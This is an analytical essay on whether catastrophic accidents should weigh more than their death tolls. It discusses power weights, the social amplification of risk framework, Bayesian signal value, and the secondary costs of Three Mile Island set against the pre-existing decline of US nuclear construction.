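# Social Amplification and Secondary Consequences as Grounds for Giving Large Accidents Extra Weight

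## Why a large accident might count for more than its deaths

Under standard cost-benefit analysis, one accident that kills 300 people is as bad as 300 separate accidents that kill one person each, because the analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum per death, called the value of a statistical life. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) cites a US Environmental Protection Agency figure of about $8 million per death, which comes to $2.4 billion in either case.

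Some engineers, regulators and economists have thought that a single large accident should count for more than its deaths. One argument for this view concerns the accident's later effects. A crash or an explosion can lead people to distrust the firms and officials responsible, regulators to close or restrict a whole industry, and customers to avoid places and products for years. If the resulting losses are heavy and come mainly from large accidents, a safety budget based on deaths alone leaves too little for preventing large accidents.

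### Three kinds of consequence

The direct consequences of an accident are the deaths, injuries and physical damage that the accident itself causes. Its secondary consequences are all the later losses it leads to. If a passenger train derails, the direct consequences might be five deaths, forty injuries, and the destruction of its carriages and half a kilometre of track.

The wreck then blocks the line for a week, so commuters arrive late and a factory stops work because it has run out of parts. These secondary consequences are event-imposed, meaning that they follow physically or practically from the damage and would occur even if nobody thought any worse of the railway. Meanwhile, some passengers start to drive instead, the regulator orders trains to run slowly on every similar stretch of track in the country, and the operator loses its next contract. These consequences are society-imposed,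 because they come from how people and institutions react to the accident.

A single closure can cause both event-imposed and society-imposed delays. If crews need one week to clear the track, and the regulator keeps the line shut for three more while inspectors look for the same fault elsewhere, the delays in the first week are event-imposed because trains cannot run on a blocked track. The later delays are society-imposed because the regulator chose to keep the line shut, so it is debatable whether to attribute them to the accident.

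Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, made a similar distinction in *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* (1980). He separated the personal, direct impact of deaths from their indirect impact on society, built a model of preferences for each, then combined the two models.

### Weighting the death toll

The simplest way to give large accidents extra weight is a power weight, which treats an accident that kills N people as N^alpha times as serious as one death. If alpha is 1, this is a plain count of deaths. Large accidents get extra weight if alpha is above 1, while if it is below 1, each further death in the same accident adds less than the one before.

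| Death toll (N) | alpha = 1 | alpha = 1.2 | alpha = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 251 | 10,000 |
| 300 | 300 | 939 | 90,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,981 | 1,000,000 |

Three hundred single deaths score 300 whatever the value of alpha. One accident with 300 deaths scores 939 if alpha is 1.2, and 90,000 if alpha is 2.

In 1975 the physicist Richard Wilson proposed weighting each accident by the square of the number of people it kills. This weight is so strong that a regulator who applied it consistently would prefer 9,999 accidents that each kill one person to a single accident that kills 100.

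Griesmeyer and Okrent (1981), two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a much milder proposal in *Risk Management and Decision Rules for Light Water Reactors*. Their safety goals for nuclear reactors included "a small element of risk aversion", with a tentative exponent of 1.2 on the number of deaths. The exponent appears in a trial version of the goals that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards sent in October 1980 to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which it advises. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the committee applied the exponent only to early deaths and counted delayed cancer deaths one for one. It also suggested spending up to $5 million to avert each "equivalent" early death, meaning each death after weighting. For an accident with 100 early deaths, the exponent therefore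 raises the justified spending from $500 million to about $1.26 billion.

The committee said it wanted to give plant owners and designers a reason to reduce the catastrophic potential of accidents. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, which Griesmeyer and Okrent submitted to the US Department of Energy in December 1980, gives a more general reason for the extra weight. They wrote that a society can usually plan for large losses that recur at a steady rate, but that after a large catastrophe its resilience, or ability to recover, also matters. This is an argument from secondary consequences, since the same number of deaths does more harm if they happen all at once and weaken a society's ability to cope. However, the argument would support a coefficient of 1.1 or 1.5 about as well as 1.2. The numerical guidelines that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in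 1982 and 1983 contained no such coefficient.

Even a small exponent greatly increases the weight given to very rare, very large disasters. Rheinberger and Treich quote a thought experiment by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. One problem has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third is certain to kill 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in each case. Raising each death toll to an alpha of 1.2 before multiplying by its probability gives scores of roughly 9,100, 660 and 580. Sunstein would give priority to the most catastrophic problem, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. That claim is hard to deny, since few institutions would survive to help anyone recover. Such disproportionate harm is much less obvious for accidents the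 size of a derailment or a chemical fire, which make up most of those that regulators deal with.

Regulators can also draw the weighting as a line on a chart that plots the yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more people against N, with both scales logarithmic. Risks above the line are intolerable. If the line has a slope of −1, accidents ten times as deadly may happen a tenth as often. A steeper line gives large accidents extra weight by requiring them to be rarer than that.

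F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority had proposed a line of this kind for reactors in 1967, though he measured accidents by the radioactive iodine released, not by deaths. His line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. Griesmeyer and Okrent report that later British papers, one of them by Farmer and a colleague, used a slope of −1, which gives large accidents no extra weight. They also describe a 1977 scheme for buildings and bridges from a British construction research association. It lowered the permitted risk of collapse in proportion to the number of people in or near a structure, and by a further factor of ten for dams and places of assembly compared with homes and offices. The association thought that society already spent disproportionately on preventing large failures, and wanted to give that tendency a more rational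 basis.

### Two other grounds for extra weight

A power weight is calculated the same way whatever the reason for adopting it. Besides secondary consequences, people have defended extra weight on two grounds, which need separate treatment because the evidence for or against them is different.

One possible reason is a plain dislike of many deaths at once. In Rheinberger and Treich's definition, a person who is averse to catastrophe, given two risks with the same expected number of deaths, prefers the one with the narrower spread of possible death tolls, which has less chance of very few deaths and less chance of very many. Nuclear engineers argued in the 1970s that the public had this preference, because it seemed to tolerate everyday hazards but fear rare disasters.

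Most surveys, however, suggest that people are more concerned to prevent many small accidents than one large one. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) draws on a survey in which several hundred students chose between reducing the frequency of single-death accidents and that of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents. Of 222 people questioned about the London Underground in a 1995 study, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Of 19 such results tabulated by Rheinberger and Treich, 13 show a preference for the more catastrophic risk, three show aversion to it, and three are mixed. Of the three that show aversion, one comes from a survey about power generation that included nuclear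 accidents and another from a sample of 22 senior French officials.

The questions are all hypothetical, and the answers depend on wording. Many people change their answers when a question describes lives saved instead of lives lost. Even so, the answers provide little support for giving large accidents extra weight on the basis of preference alone.

Two air travel cases show why the preference is so unsteady. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has an unidentified defect. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but if they fly together, it is very unlikely that some will survive to mourn the others. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately. A crash that killed both would be worse than two separate crashes because of a secondary consequence, the loss of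 the country's leader and the leader's replacement on the same day. The deaths themselves would be no worse for happening together.

The remaining ground for extra weight is uncertainty about how large an accident could become. Analysts have too little experience of rare disasters to check their estimates against, and the true death toll may be far above the calculated one. Extra weight would then serve as a margin for error. J. Bowen, whose 1975 proposal Griesmeyer and Okrent review, pointed out that after a disaster it would be hard to tell bad luck from an analysis that had greatly underestimated the risk. So instead of adding weight, Bowen kept the ordinary limit on accident frequency for plants that could cause a disaster, but wanted the analyst to show with about 99% confidence that the plant met it. That seems a more natural response to doubtful estimates than a power weight, which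 multiplies a doubtful death toll by a still larger number. Better knowledge would also weaken this ground, but not the one based on secondary consequences, because a disaster could close an industry even if everyone had predicted its death toll exactly.

### The argument in five premises

The argument from secondary consequences needs five premises:

1. Accidents have secondary consequences.
2. These consequences are large beside the direct harm.
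3. They grow faster than the death toll.
4. A public decision-maker should count them.
5. A weight on the death toll is a good way to count them.

Few people would dispute that accidents have some secondary consequences, but it is hard to decide which later losses to attribute to an accident. If an industry was already shrinking when the accident happened, only the decline beyond what would have happened anyway is a consequence of the accident. If the losses from that extra decline are only a few per cent of the direct harm, an analyst can leave them out without changing many decisions.

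Secondary losses make one large accident worse than many small ones with the same total deaths only if they rise more than in proportion to the death toll. This premise is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that losses are measured in units of one death and that secondary losses are always four times the death toll. An accident that kills 300 people then causes a total loss of 1,500 units, and so do 300 accidents that kill one person each. Secondary losses here are a strong reason to spend more on safety, but no reason to favour preventing the large accident. If every fatal accident instead sets off an inquiry and a closure that add 20 units, whatever its size, the large accident causes a loss of 320 units and the small ones a total of 6,300, so the small ones deserve priority. But if secondary losses equal one hundredth of the square of the death toll, the large accident is worse, at 1,200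 units against 303.

Whether a public decision-maker should count these losses depends partly on their kind. A transport ministry that ignored the delays from a blocked line would underestimate the cost of the accident. Losses from public reaction are more contentious, because the reaction may rest on a mistake. If passengers stop using a railway that is still safer than the road, the ministry could count the lost traffic as a cost of the derailment, or it could try to correct the belief that the railway is less safe. Counting the lost traffic means spending money that could have saved more lives elsewhere.

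Someone could accept all of this and still reject the power weight, which uses an accident's death toll to represent its secondary losses. That works only if the death toll predicts those losses reasonably well. The standard counterexample is the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which caused large secondary losses without large radiological effects outside the plant. Slovic and colleagues rejected every function of N as a measure of an accident's impact on society. An analyst who shares their doubts can estimate each secondary loss and its probability separately, and count each death as one.

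## How reactions to an accident spread, and what the accident is taken to signal

After a derailment, the regulator who keeps the line shut and the passengers who switch to driving act mostly on what they have heard, since few saw the wreck. Society-imposed consequences therefore depend on how news of an accident spreads and what people conclude from it.

The standard account of this process is *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988). Its eight authors worked at Clark University in Massachusetts and at Decision Research, a research institute in Oregon. They wanted to explain why hazards that technical experts considered minor sometimes caused great public concern and heavy economic losses. They proposed that communication and social response can enlarge the effects of a hazard event (social amplification) or shrink them (attenuation). Nevada's Nuclear Waste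 Project Office helped pay for the work, and many of its examples are nuclear.

### From the event to its ripples

The process starts with an event, such as an accident, the discovery of chemicals leaking from a waste site, or a report that people have been eating contaminated food.

A few people experience the event directly. Everyone else learns about it from the news, or from friends, neighbours and co-workers. Kasperson and colleagues thought that four features of this information could raise concern, even if the information was wrong. The first is volume, because repeated stories hold attention on one hazard and remind people of earlier failures. The second is open disagreement among experts, which makes people doubt that anyone understands the danger. The third is drama. For example, during the accident at Three Mile Island, people heard that a hydrogen bubble might explode within two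 days and blow the head off the reactor. The fourth is the associations that some words carry, so a waste disposal site may alarm people more if newspapers call it a dump.

The information passes through "amplification stations", the people and organisations that receive a message, change it and pass it on, such as scientists, regulators, journalists, campaign groups and circles of friends. Whoever receives the message takes in only part of it, interprets that part using rules of thumb, and judges it by their own values. They then check their view against the views of people around them, and decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it.

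The changes can begin with the scientists who assess a risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide (EDB), a chemical farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was already very worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol also released a significant amount of EDB into the air. Politicians, journalists and the public therefore heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not from air.

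Experimenters have since studied how messages change as they pass between people. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave volunteers balanced information about a topic and had each person write a message for the next one in a chain. The further a message travelled, the more negative statements it contained, especially on topics that people dread. Showing the original information again to people in some of the chains did not reduce the bias. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, describes another experiment in which messages became shorter and less accurate over chains of ten people. Outside a laboratory, people can usually consult more than one source.

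People then act on what they have heard. They stop buying a product, avoid a place, join a protest or demand new rules, and firms and officials respond. The results can include lost sales, lower house prices, more expensive insurance, stricter regulation, extra training for staff and less trust in institutions. Almost all of these consequences are society-imposed. The framework hardly covers event-imposed ones, such as delays from a blocked line.

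Other people notice these consequences and react to them. The 1988 paper compares this to the ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The effects reach the victims first, then the company or agency responsible, then other firms in the industry, and in extreme cases other industries and distant countries. The 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues includes a British example in which distrust spread from one technology to another. In workshops, members of the public discussed new methods for removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Many doubted assurances that the methods were safe because they remembered similar assurances about fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock underground. The workshops recorded only attitudes, so it is unclear whether the distrust has cost carbon removal any money.

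Reactions can also change the physical danger. According to the 1988 paper, operators around the world shut down and restarted their nuclear plants more often after Three Mile Island to carry out safety checks, although shutting down and starting up are the riskiest phases of operation. An analyst who counts an accident's secondary consequences must therefore include any accidents that the precautions cause, as well as those they prevent.

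### Contaminated cheese and radon gas

One of the authors' examples of amplification is Vacherin Mont d'Or, a prestigious cheese that both Swiss and French firms make. Switzerland recalled 200 tons of it because of bacterial contamination and ordered it incinerated. French producers were pleased at first because they expected to gain customers, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%. The recall did not cover the French cheese, so the French firms lost sales only because of how buyers reacted. The 25% figure comes from a January 1988 newspaper report, which could not show how long the slump would last.

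Radon, a radioactive gas that occurs naturally in the ground and can build up inside houses, is an example of attenuation. One news story from the period, collected in *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993), attributed 5,000 to 20,000 of the 100,000 lung cancer deaths in the US each year to radon. The public nevertheless showed relatively little interest in it, perhaps partly because radon has no operator to accuse of negligence.

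Attenuation also causes harm, but the harm is easy to miss because it comes from what people fail to do. A householder who has heard little about radon does not test the house for it, and the exposure continues. A rule giving extra weight to large accidents would not help, since radon's victims die one at a time, and it could draw money away from preventing their deaths.

### Two early tests

Ortwin Renn and four colleagues published an early test of the framework in the *Journal of Social Issues* in 1992, using data on 128 hazard events. Experts estimated the physical damage from each event, and the researchers measured news coverage using a database of stories. Students rated how risky the events seemed and how they would respond, and a panel of specialists judged the wider effects on society.

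Press coverage was roughly proportional to physical damage. Among hazards that did similar damage, dread was the only aspect of perceived risk associated with heavier coverage. These findings are evidence against the common view that the press stirs up fear over minor hazards. The number of people exposed to a hazard also influenced perceived risk and readiness to act more than the number killed or injured did, an early hint that the death toll may be a poor guide to an accident's wider effects.

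Burns was one of that team. The following year Burns and colleagues tried to work out by what route each factor influenced the outcome. They used 108 events, nearly all of them from North America between 1976 and 1987, which they chose from the index of the *New York Times* to cover hazards as different as vaccines, air crashes and acid rain. Their data came from four sources:

- A physicist, a chemist and a geographer rated the physical consequences of each event: its casualties, its property damage, and its scale, meaning how many people and how large an area it exposed to harm.
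- A news database showed how many follow-up stories appeared and for how long.
- Students at the University of Oregon read a very short summary of each event, such as "Child suffers brain damage from routine vaccination". They rated how badly it implied that those in charge were managing such risks, how likely similar harm was in future, how much the event worried them, and how far they would act to reduce the risk.
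- Twelve specialists in risk analysis, journalism, law and politics scored the event's political and economic impact from 0 to 10.

The team then fitted a structural model, a set of linked regressions in which one factor can affect the outcome through another. Its effects are in standard deviations. For example, an effect of 0.32 for media coverage means that events with coverage one standard deviation above average tended to have a societal impact 0.32 standard deviations above average, with the other factors held constant.

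In the main version of the model, public response had the largest effect on societal impact (0.50), followed by perceived mismanagement (0.23) and casualties (0.17). Casualties affected societal impact partly through media coverage, and had no detectable direct effect on public response. Perceived mismanagement affected societal impact only through public response. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived mismanagement was associated with an increase of 0.46 standard deviations in public response, and half of that increase was passed on to societal impact.

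A collision between a van and a pickup truck that killed five people scored 1.15 out of 8 for the students' willingness to act, while the discovery of EDB in flour and pancake mix scored 5.08. The EDB discovery was also among the top 5% of events for perceived mismanagement. A manufacturer's voluntary recall of candy bars after it found salmonella in them was in the bottom 5%, although both events involved contaminated food.

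Burns and colleagues concluded that the public's judgement of management affects an event's impact more than its casualties do. However, their other estimates cast doubt on this ranking. They fitted the model again with a second statistical method, partial least squares, which copes better with small samples. They then repeated both estimates with a new group of students and a new panel of twelve specialists. Multiplying out the coefficients they published for each version gives these total effects on societal impact:

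| Data and method | Casualties | Perceived mismanagement | Scale of event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sample, main method | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| First sample, partial least squares | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Second sample, main method | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Second sample, partial least squares | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Samples combined, main method | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Perceived mismanagement has a fairly steady effect, between 0.21 and 0.30. The effect of casualties varies much more, and it is larger than the effect of mismanagement in both samples when estimated with partial least squares. The study is therefore decent evidence that an event has more impact if people blame those in charge, but weak evidence that blame matters more than casualties.

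The sample also had so few mass-casualty events that the model could easily have failed to detect a strong effect of very high death tolls. Casualty scores averaged 1.71 on a nine-point scale and never rose above 6. An air crash at Dallas–Fort Worth that killed 137 people scored 4.

A more basic weakness is that nobody measured actual effects, such as lost sales or factory closures. The specialists judged the societal impact, and the students reported what they would do, which may differ from what they or other people would do in practice. The model also could not show whether news coverage changes perceptions, because many of the students knew of an event only from the summary. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food, in which perceived risk rose with media attention and seemed to fall as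 that attention declined. Perceived benefits stayed low for at least a year, however, so a product's reputation can remain damaged after the alarm has faded.

### Accidents as warnings

People may care about mismanagement because it makes further accidents more likely. An accident's signal value is the degree to which people take it as evidence that similar or worse accidents are more likely than they had thought. Kasperson and colleagues contrasted a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory. The wreck may kill many people but cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because the public thinks it understands railways. The reactor accident may cause great alarm even if it hurts nobody, because people conclude that the operators do not understand the risk or cannot control it. Some events with high signal value involve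 no physical damage. For example, if a regulator resigns on grounds of conscience, people may infer that the remaining officials are hiding something.

In 1984, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rejected every function of the death toll as a measure of social impact, basing much of their case on two rating studies. In one, 21 women rated ten hypothetical accidents, including a bus skidding off an icy road and killing 27 people, and a partial reactor meltdown that kills one person but releases no radiation outside the plant. They rated how much they would learn from each accident about the danger of the activity, and how serious it was in several respects. Their ratings of grief and suffering followed the death toll, but their ratings of how worried they would feel and how much effort should go into investigating the accident depended more on how informative they thought it was.

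In the other study, 78 students rated 30 hazards for signal potential, meaning how far an accident of that kind would serve as a warning to society that similar or worse ones might happen. Signal potential correlated .92 with dread and unfamiliarity combined, and .94 with judged seriousness.

Both samples were small, and neither represented the general public. Correlations as high as .94 are also slightly suspicious, because the students may have treated signal potential and seriousness as nearly the same question. If so, the figure does not show that one leads to the other. Averaging answers across a group also tends to produce higher correlations than those found among individuals. Still, both studies are consistent with the reactions to Three Mile Island. In *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, Kasperson (2012) concluded that events have a high potential for further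 effects if people dread them or understand them poorly, and that these effects may reach even unrelated technologies.

### How much one accident can reveal

It can be quite reasonable to draw a large conclusion from one accident. Suppose a new kind of chemical plant has opened, and nobody knows exactly how safe it is. The designers are 99% sure that it will have an accident once in 10,000 years of operation. They allow a 1% chance that they have overlooked something, and that the true rate is once in 100 years. The expected rate is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

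0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199, or about 1 in 5,000 per year.

The plant then has an accident in its first year. Such an accident was a hundred times likelier under the higher rate, and Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the higher rate is the true one:

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 0.0001 / 0.000199 ≈ 0.50.

A possibility that seemed remote now has an even chance of being true. The expected rate rises to about 0.0051 per year, or 1 in 200, about 25 times the previous rate.

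The death toll is not part of this calculation. The conclusion is the same whether the accident killed nobody or 500 people, provided that accidents of either size are as likely at a badly designed plant as at a good one. A large accident does have more signal value than a small one if its death toll is a surprise. If the designers had been sure that no accident could kill more than ten people, an accident that killed 300 would show that they were wrong about how bad accidents can be, and perhaps also about how often they happen.

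An accident raises the expected accident rate much less when the plant design has a long safe record. Suppose that plants of this design had run for a total of 1,000 years without an accident. That record would be almost impossible if the rate were 1 in 100, so the probability of the higher rate would have fallen to about 1 in 2 million. One accident would then raise that probability to about 1 in 20,000, and the expected rate would increase by only 0.5%. This is why a train wreck can reasonably cause less alarm than a mishap in a new industry.

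How people react also depends on their prior beliefs. An engineer who had given the higher rate only a 1 in 10,000 chance would raise that chance to 1% after an accident in the first year, and the expected rate would only double. The engineer and the designers could therefore react very differently to the same accident without either making a mistake in reasoning. If neighbours of the plant had trusted it less than the designers did, they would be more alarmed still. A gap between expert and public reactions does not prove whether the public is being irrational.

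However, bad news of this kind is not itself a harm, because the accident did not make the design any more dangerous. If the true rate is 1 in 100, it was 1 in 100 the day before the accident. Any future deaths will result from the bad design, so an analyst would be wrong to add those expected deaths to the harm done by the accident. The discovery may even save lives, because the owners can now repair the plants or close them.

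The secondary harms come from how people respond to the accident. Suppose there are 100 plants of this design and the regulator closes them all for a year. If the true accident rate is 1 in 100 per plant per year, the closure prevents one accident on average. If it is 1 in 10,000, the closure prevents a hundredth of an accident, for the same loss of output. With even odds between the two rates, the regulator can expect to prevent about half an accident, and must decide whether that is worth a year of the whole industry's production. An inspection that could show which rate is correct might be much better value. Fear among the plants' neighbours is also a harm, but it too is a response, and it depends on what they believe rather than on the true rate.

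Signal value can explain why an accident has large secondary consequences, but it does not measure their size. Two accidents could change people's estimates of risk equally and still have very different costs if one led to a week of inspections and the other to the closure of an industry. Part of the cost of either response may also go toward measures that actually reduce risk.

### Amplified compared with what?

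Calling a reaction amplified seems to require an unamplified level to compare it with. Arie Rip and Steve Rayner raised this problem as soon as the framework appeared in 1988. *It was like the Titanic*, a 2019 James Hutton Institute blog post by a risk researcher, gives the example of Twitter mentions of the Zika virus. A researcher can count them, but nothing in the framework determines how many would be too many. In most controversies, some people think the risk is exaggerated while others want more attention paid to it, so people can use "amplified" to dismiss a concern or "attenuated" to demand action on a risk.

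The post also criticizes the word "amplification" for having two meanings. It can mean that people talk about a risk more, or that the risk leads to more harm. These do not always go together. Few people were discussing the danger at Grenfell Tower, the London block of flats that burned in 2017, and this lack of attention, or attenuation, made the danger worse. If attenuation were simply the opposite of amplification, it should have made the danger smaller.

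The 1988 paper anticipated some of this criticism. It rejected the idea that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, and suggested that amplification can correct technical estimates that leave out important losses. Yet it also described some hazards as minor and others, such as radon and smoking, as receiving too little attention, and it is hard to see how it could do so without using expert estimates as a standard. In their 2003 review of fifteen years of research, the framework's developers replied that they had not meant to imply that a single true baseline always exists, particularly where experts disagree.

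By 2022, Kasperson and colleagues thought that later researchers had dealt with the objection by changing the question. These researchers ask how different groups form views of a risk that others contest, rather than how far the public departs from the correct view. They avoid privileging the experts, but they also stop trying to say which reactions are too strong. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (2025) still notes the lack of clear criteria for amplification.

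The problem is less serious for an analyst who only wants to add up losses. The analyst needs to know how much cheese buyers would have bought without the recall, not how worried they ought to have been. This may be hard to estimate, but it is an ordinary question of cause and effect. The right level of concern matters only if the analyst wants to leave out losses that come from mistaken reactions.

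### Whether the framework predicts anything

A more damaging criticism, for anyone hoping to forecast secondary consequences, is that the framework seems to fit every outcome. One can say that society amplified an accident that led to a boycott and attenuated one that led to nothing. The framework's originators did not claim to have a full theory, and they left open whether anyone could ever predict specific public responses.

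*Social amplification of risk and the layering method*, a chapter in a 2003 volume edited by Pidgeon, Kasperson and Slovic, sets out the framework as a causal sequence in which information flows from sources through channels to social stations and then to individuals, whose behaviour causes the ripples. In principle, researchers could test this order by checking whether people change their behaviour before or after coverage increases. But the sequence is the same for every hazard, so it can't be used to predict whether an accident will close an industry or be forgotten within a month.

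Researchers working for the UK's Health and Safety Executive reached a similar view in 2001. They set out to derive testable hypotheses about what triggers amplification, and concluded that the framework needed new concepts to have predictive power. One concept they suggested was the critical point, at which the public image of a hazard suddenly changes direction, speed or strength.

The researchers who developed the framework have largely accepted the point. In 2003 they defended it mainly as a way to bring rival theories into contact. In their 2022 review they call it "a conceptual framework and not a theory", useful for organising evidence and suggesting hypotheses. Other researchers, writing in the same journal issue, applied it to the opioid crisis in the United States. It helped them understand why the public response remained muted before 2011 while the warning signs multiplied. But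 they could not use it to judge whether society's responses were appropriate, and they found it better suited to studying the past than to prediction.

Changes in the media make forecasting harder still. The 108 events that Burns and colleagues studied date from a time when a few newspapers and broadcasters supplied most of the news. Now messages can travel around the world in minutes, and according to the 2022 review, social media algorithms help determine which ones people see. An effect of 0.32 for newspaper coverage in the 1980s is therefore a poor guide to the effect a video of an explosion would have today.

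For explicit modelling, the framework is most useful as a checklist of losses to consider, such as lost sales at rival firms, stricter rules in other countries, or distrust of a related technology. It does not give the probability or size of these losses, so analysts have to estimate them from what followed earlier accidents.

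## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl: whether accidents stopped nuclear construction

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on Unit 2, one of two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before the operators stopped the leak, and part of the core melted. The reactor never ran again, but very little radioactive material got out of the plant.

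The EPRI Journal (1980), published by the US utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, reported a worst-case dose from Three Mile Island of 5,300 person-rem for the 2.3 million people in the area, or 0.0023 rem each on average. A later analysis put the total at no more than 2,000 person-rem. If harm is proportional to dose even at very low levels, the higher figure implies a 50% chance of one extra cancer case over 20 years, in a population that would have about 300,000 cancers anyway. The main direct consequence was therefore the wrecked reactor. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by the US Congress's auditors, estimated that decontaminating and repairing it would cost the owners $500–600 million.

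### The costs charged to the accident

The owners also had to buy electricity to replace the output of both reactors. The GAO expected this to cost about $325 million in 1980 and the same amount each year until the reactors returned to service. Unit 1 was undamaged, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept it shut until 1985. The cost of replacing Unit 2's power was event-imposed, while most of the cost for Unit 1 was society-imposed.

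Other utilities had to pay too. The NRC stopped licensing new plants for about a year and demanded changes to existing ones, and the industry set up a safety body of its own. The first round of recommendations contained 23 changes, such as instruments to show whether water was boiling in the core. The second had more than 180. The EPRI Journal's forecasts, with the GAO's two figures for the plant itself, were as follows:

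| Cost | Estimate in 1980 |
| --- | --- |
| Decontaminating and repairing Unit 2 | $500–600 million |
| Replacement power for Units 1 and 2 | $325 million a year |
| First round of safety changes, all US plants | about $1 billion |
| Second round of safety changes | up to $3.5 billion |
| Replacement power while plants stood idle or started late because of the second round | up to $32 billion |
| Oil to replace output lost through the licensing halt | $30 billion |
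| Extra fuel up to 2000 because of lost nuclear capacity | up to $500 billion |

These sums overlap, so they cannot be added. Most are also forecasts by an industry that was arguing against the new rules. The journal's forecast for the second round was between $28 million and $700 million per reactor. Two years later, *Three Mile Island-2* (1982), a symposium paper on the accident's influence on the industry, put the necessary modifications at about $50 million per plant, close to the bottom of that range.

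The first round of safety changes after Three Mile Island cost roughly twice as much as the damage to the reactor. If the half a cancer case expected from the accident counts as half a death, the harm to health comes to $4 million at the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of $8 million per death. So the argument's second premise, that secondary consequences are large compared with the direct harm, holds for Three Mile Island whether or not the accident caused plants to be cancelled. However, at least some of the changes made reactors safer, so the money spent on them was not all wasted.

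### Where the $500 billion came from

Slovic and colleagues later quoted the largest figure in the table, $500 billion, which is more than ten times any other. The EPRI Journal reached it by assuming that the lost nuclear capacity equalled 2 million barrels of oil a day for the rest of the century. Over 20 years that is 14.6 billion barrels, which implies a price of about $34 a barrel. This was roughly the price of imported oil in 1980, but oil became much cheaper in 1986 and mostly stayed cheap until 2000. The journal's $30 billion figure for the licensing halt implies only about $21 a barrel. At that price the total would be about $310 billion.

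The quantity of oil is doubtful as well. Sixteen plants had been cancelled since the accident and 30 more postponed to 1988 or later, and the journal calculated that all 46 would have displaced 1.25 million barrels a day, well short of 2 million. It is also unclear how much oil a reactor saves, since many utilities would otherwise have burned coal, not oil. At a 1980 hearing of the U.S. Congress, the chairman contrasted the industry's estimate that existing reactors displaced 548 million barrels a year with a study by a Dr Weil that put the figure between 67 and 108 million. If Weil was right and the same proportions held for the missing plants, the oil part of the bill would fall from $500 billion to between $60 billion and $100 billion, though utilities would also have had to buy coal.

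Finally, the $500 billion is the cost of fuel, without subtracting what utilities saved by not finishing the reactors they cancelled. It also treats all of the missing capacity as a result of the accident. The journal mentioned slower growth in demand and difficulty in raising capital, but it called the uncertainty created by regulators after the accident "the dominant factor".

### An industry already in decline

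Hultman and Koomey (2013) dispute this in *Three Mile Island*, a short history in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointing out that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. They had given the evidence at greater length in a blog post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011). New orders had become rare by the mid-1970s, and the last came in 1978. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

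Slower growth in demand was, in their view, one of the most important reasons. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year since 1960, fast enough to double in ten years. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 it grew by about 3% a year, which adds only a third in ten years. Utilities that had ordered reactors for the faster rate ended up with far too many power stations. They normally aimed for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand required, but the surplus reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until at least 1984. Scott Peters of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear trade body, said at the time that utilities had discovered they were "overcommitted".

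Interest rates were also rising, and peaked at about 20% around 1980. High rates are especially bad for nuclear plants because most of their cost comes before they sell any power. Builders had begun some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete, and costs were already rising fast. A 1978 law opened the electricity market to independent producers, so investors could no longer count on customers to pay for overruns.

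Utilities also cancelled coal plants between 1972 and 1983, which supports the demand explanation. But they cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units, so something must have made reactors more vulnerable. High interest rates and long construction times could explain much of the difference, and so could public opposition. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, and it treats this as suggestive evidence that local opposition raised costs. However, the anti-nuclear movement was active well before 1979, so the accident can explain only part of that opposition.

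### What the accident can explain

The Three Mile Island accident cannot have caused the collapse in new reactor orders, because the collapse came first. It might have prevented a recovery, but utilities had so much spare capacity that a recovery was unlikely before the mid-1980s anyway. The accident's effect after that is less clear, since demand kept growing and utilities did eventually need new plants.

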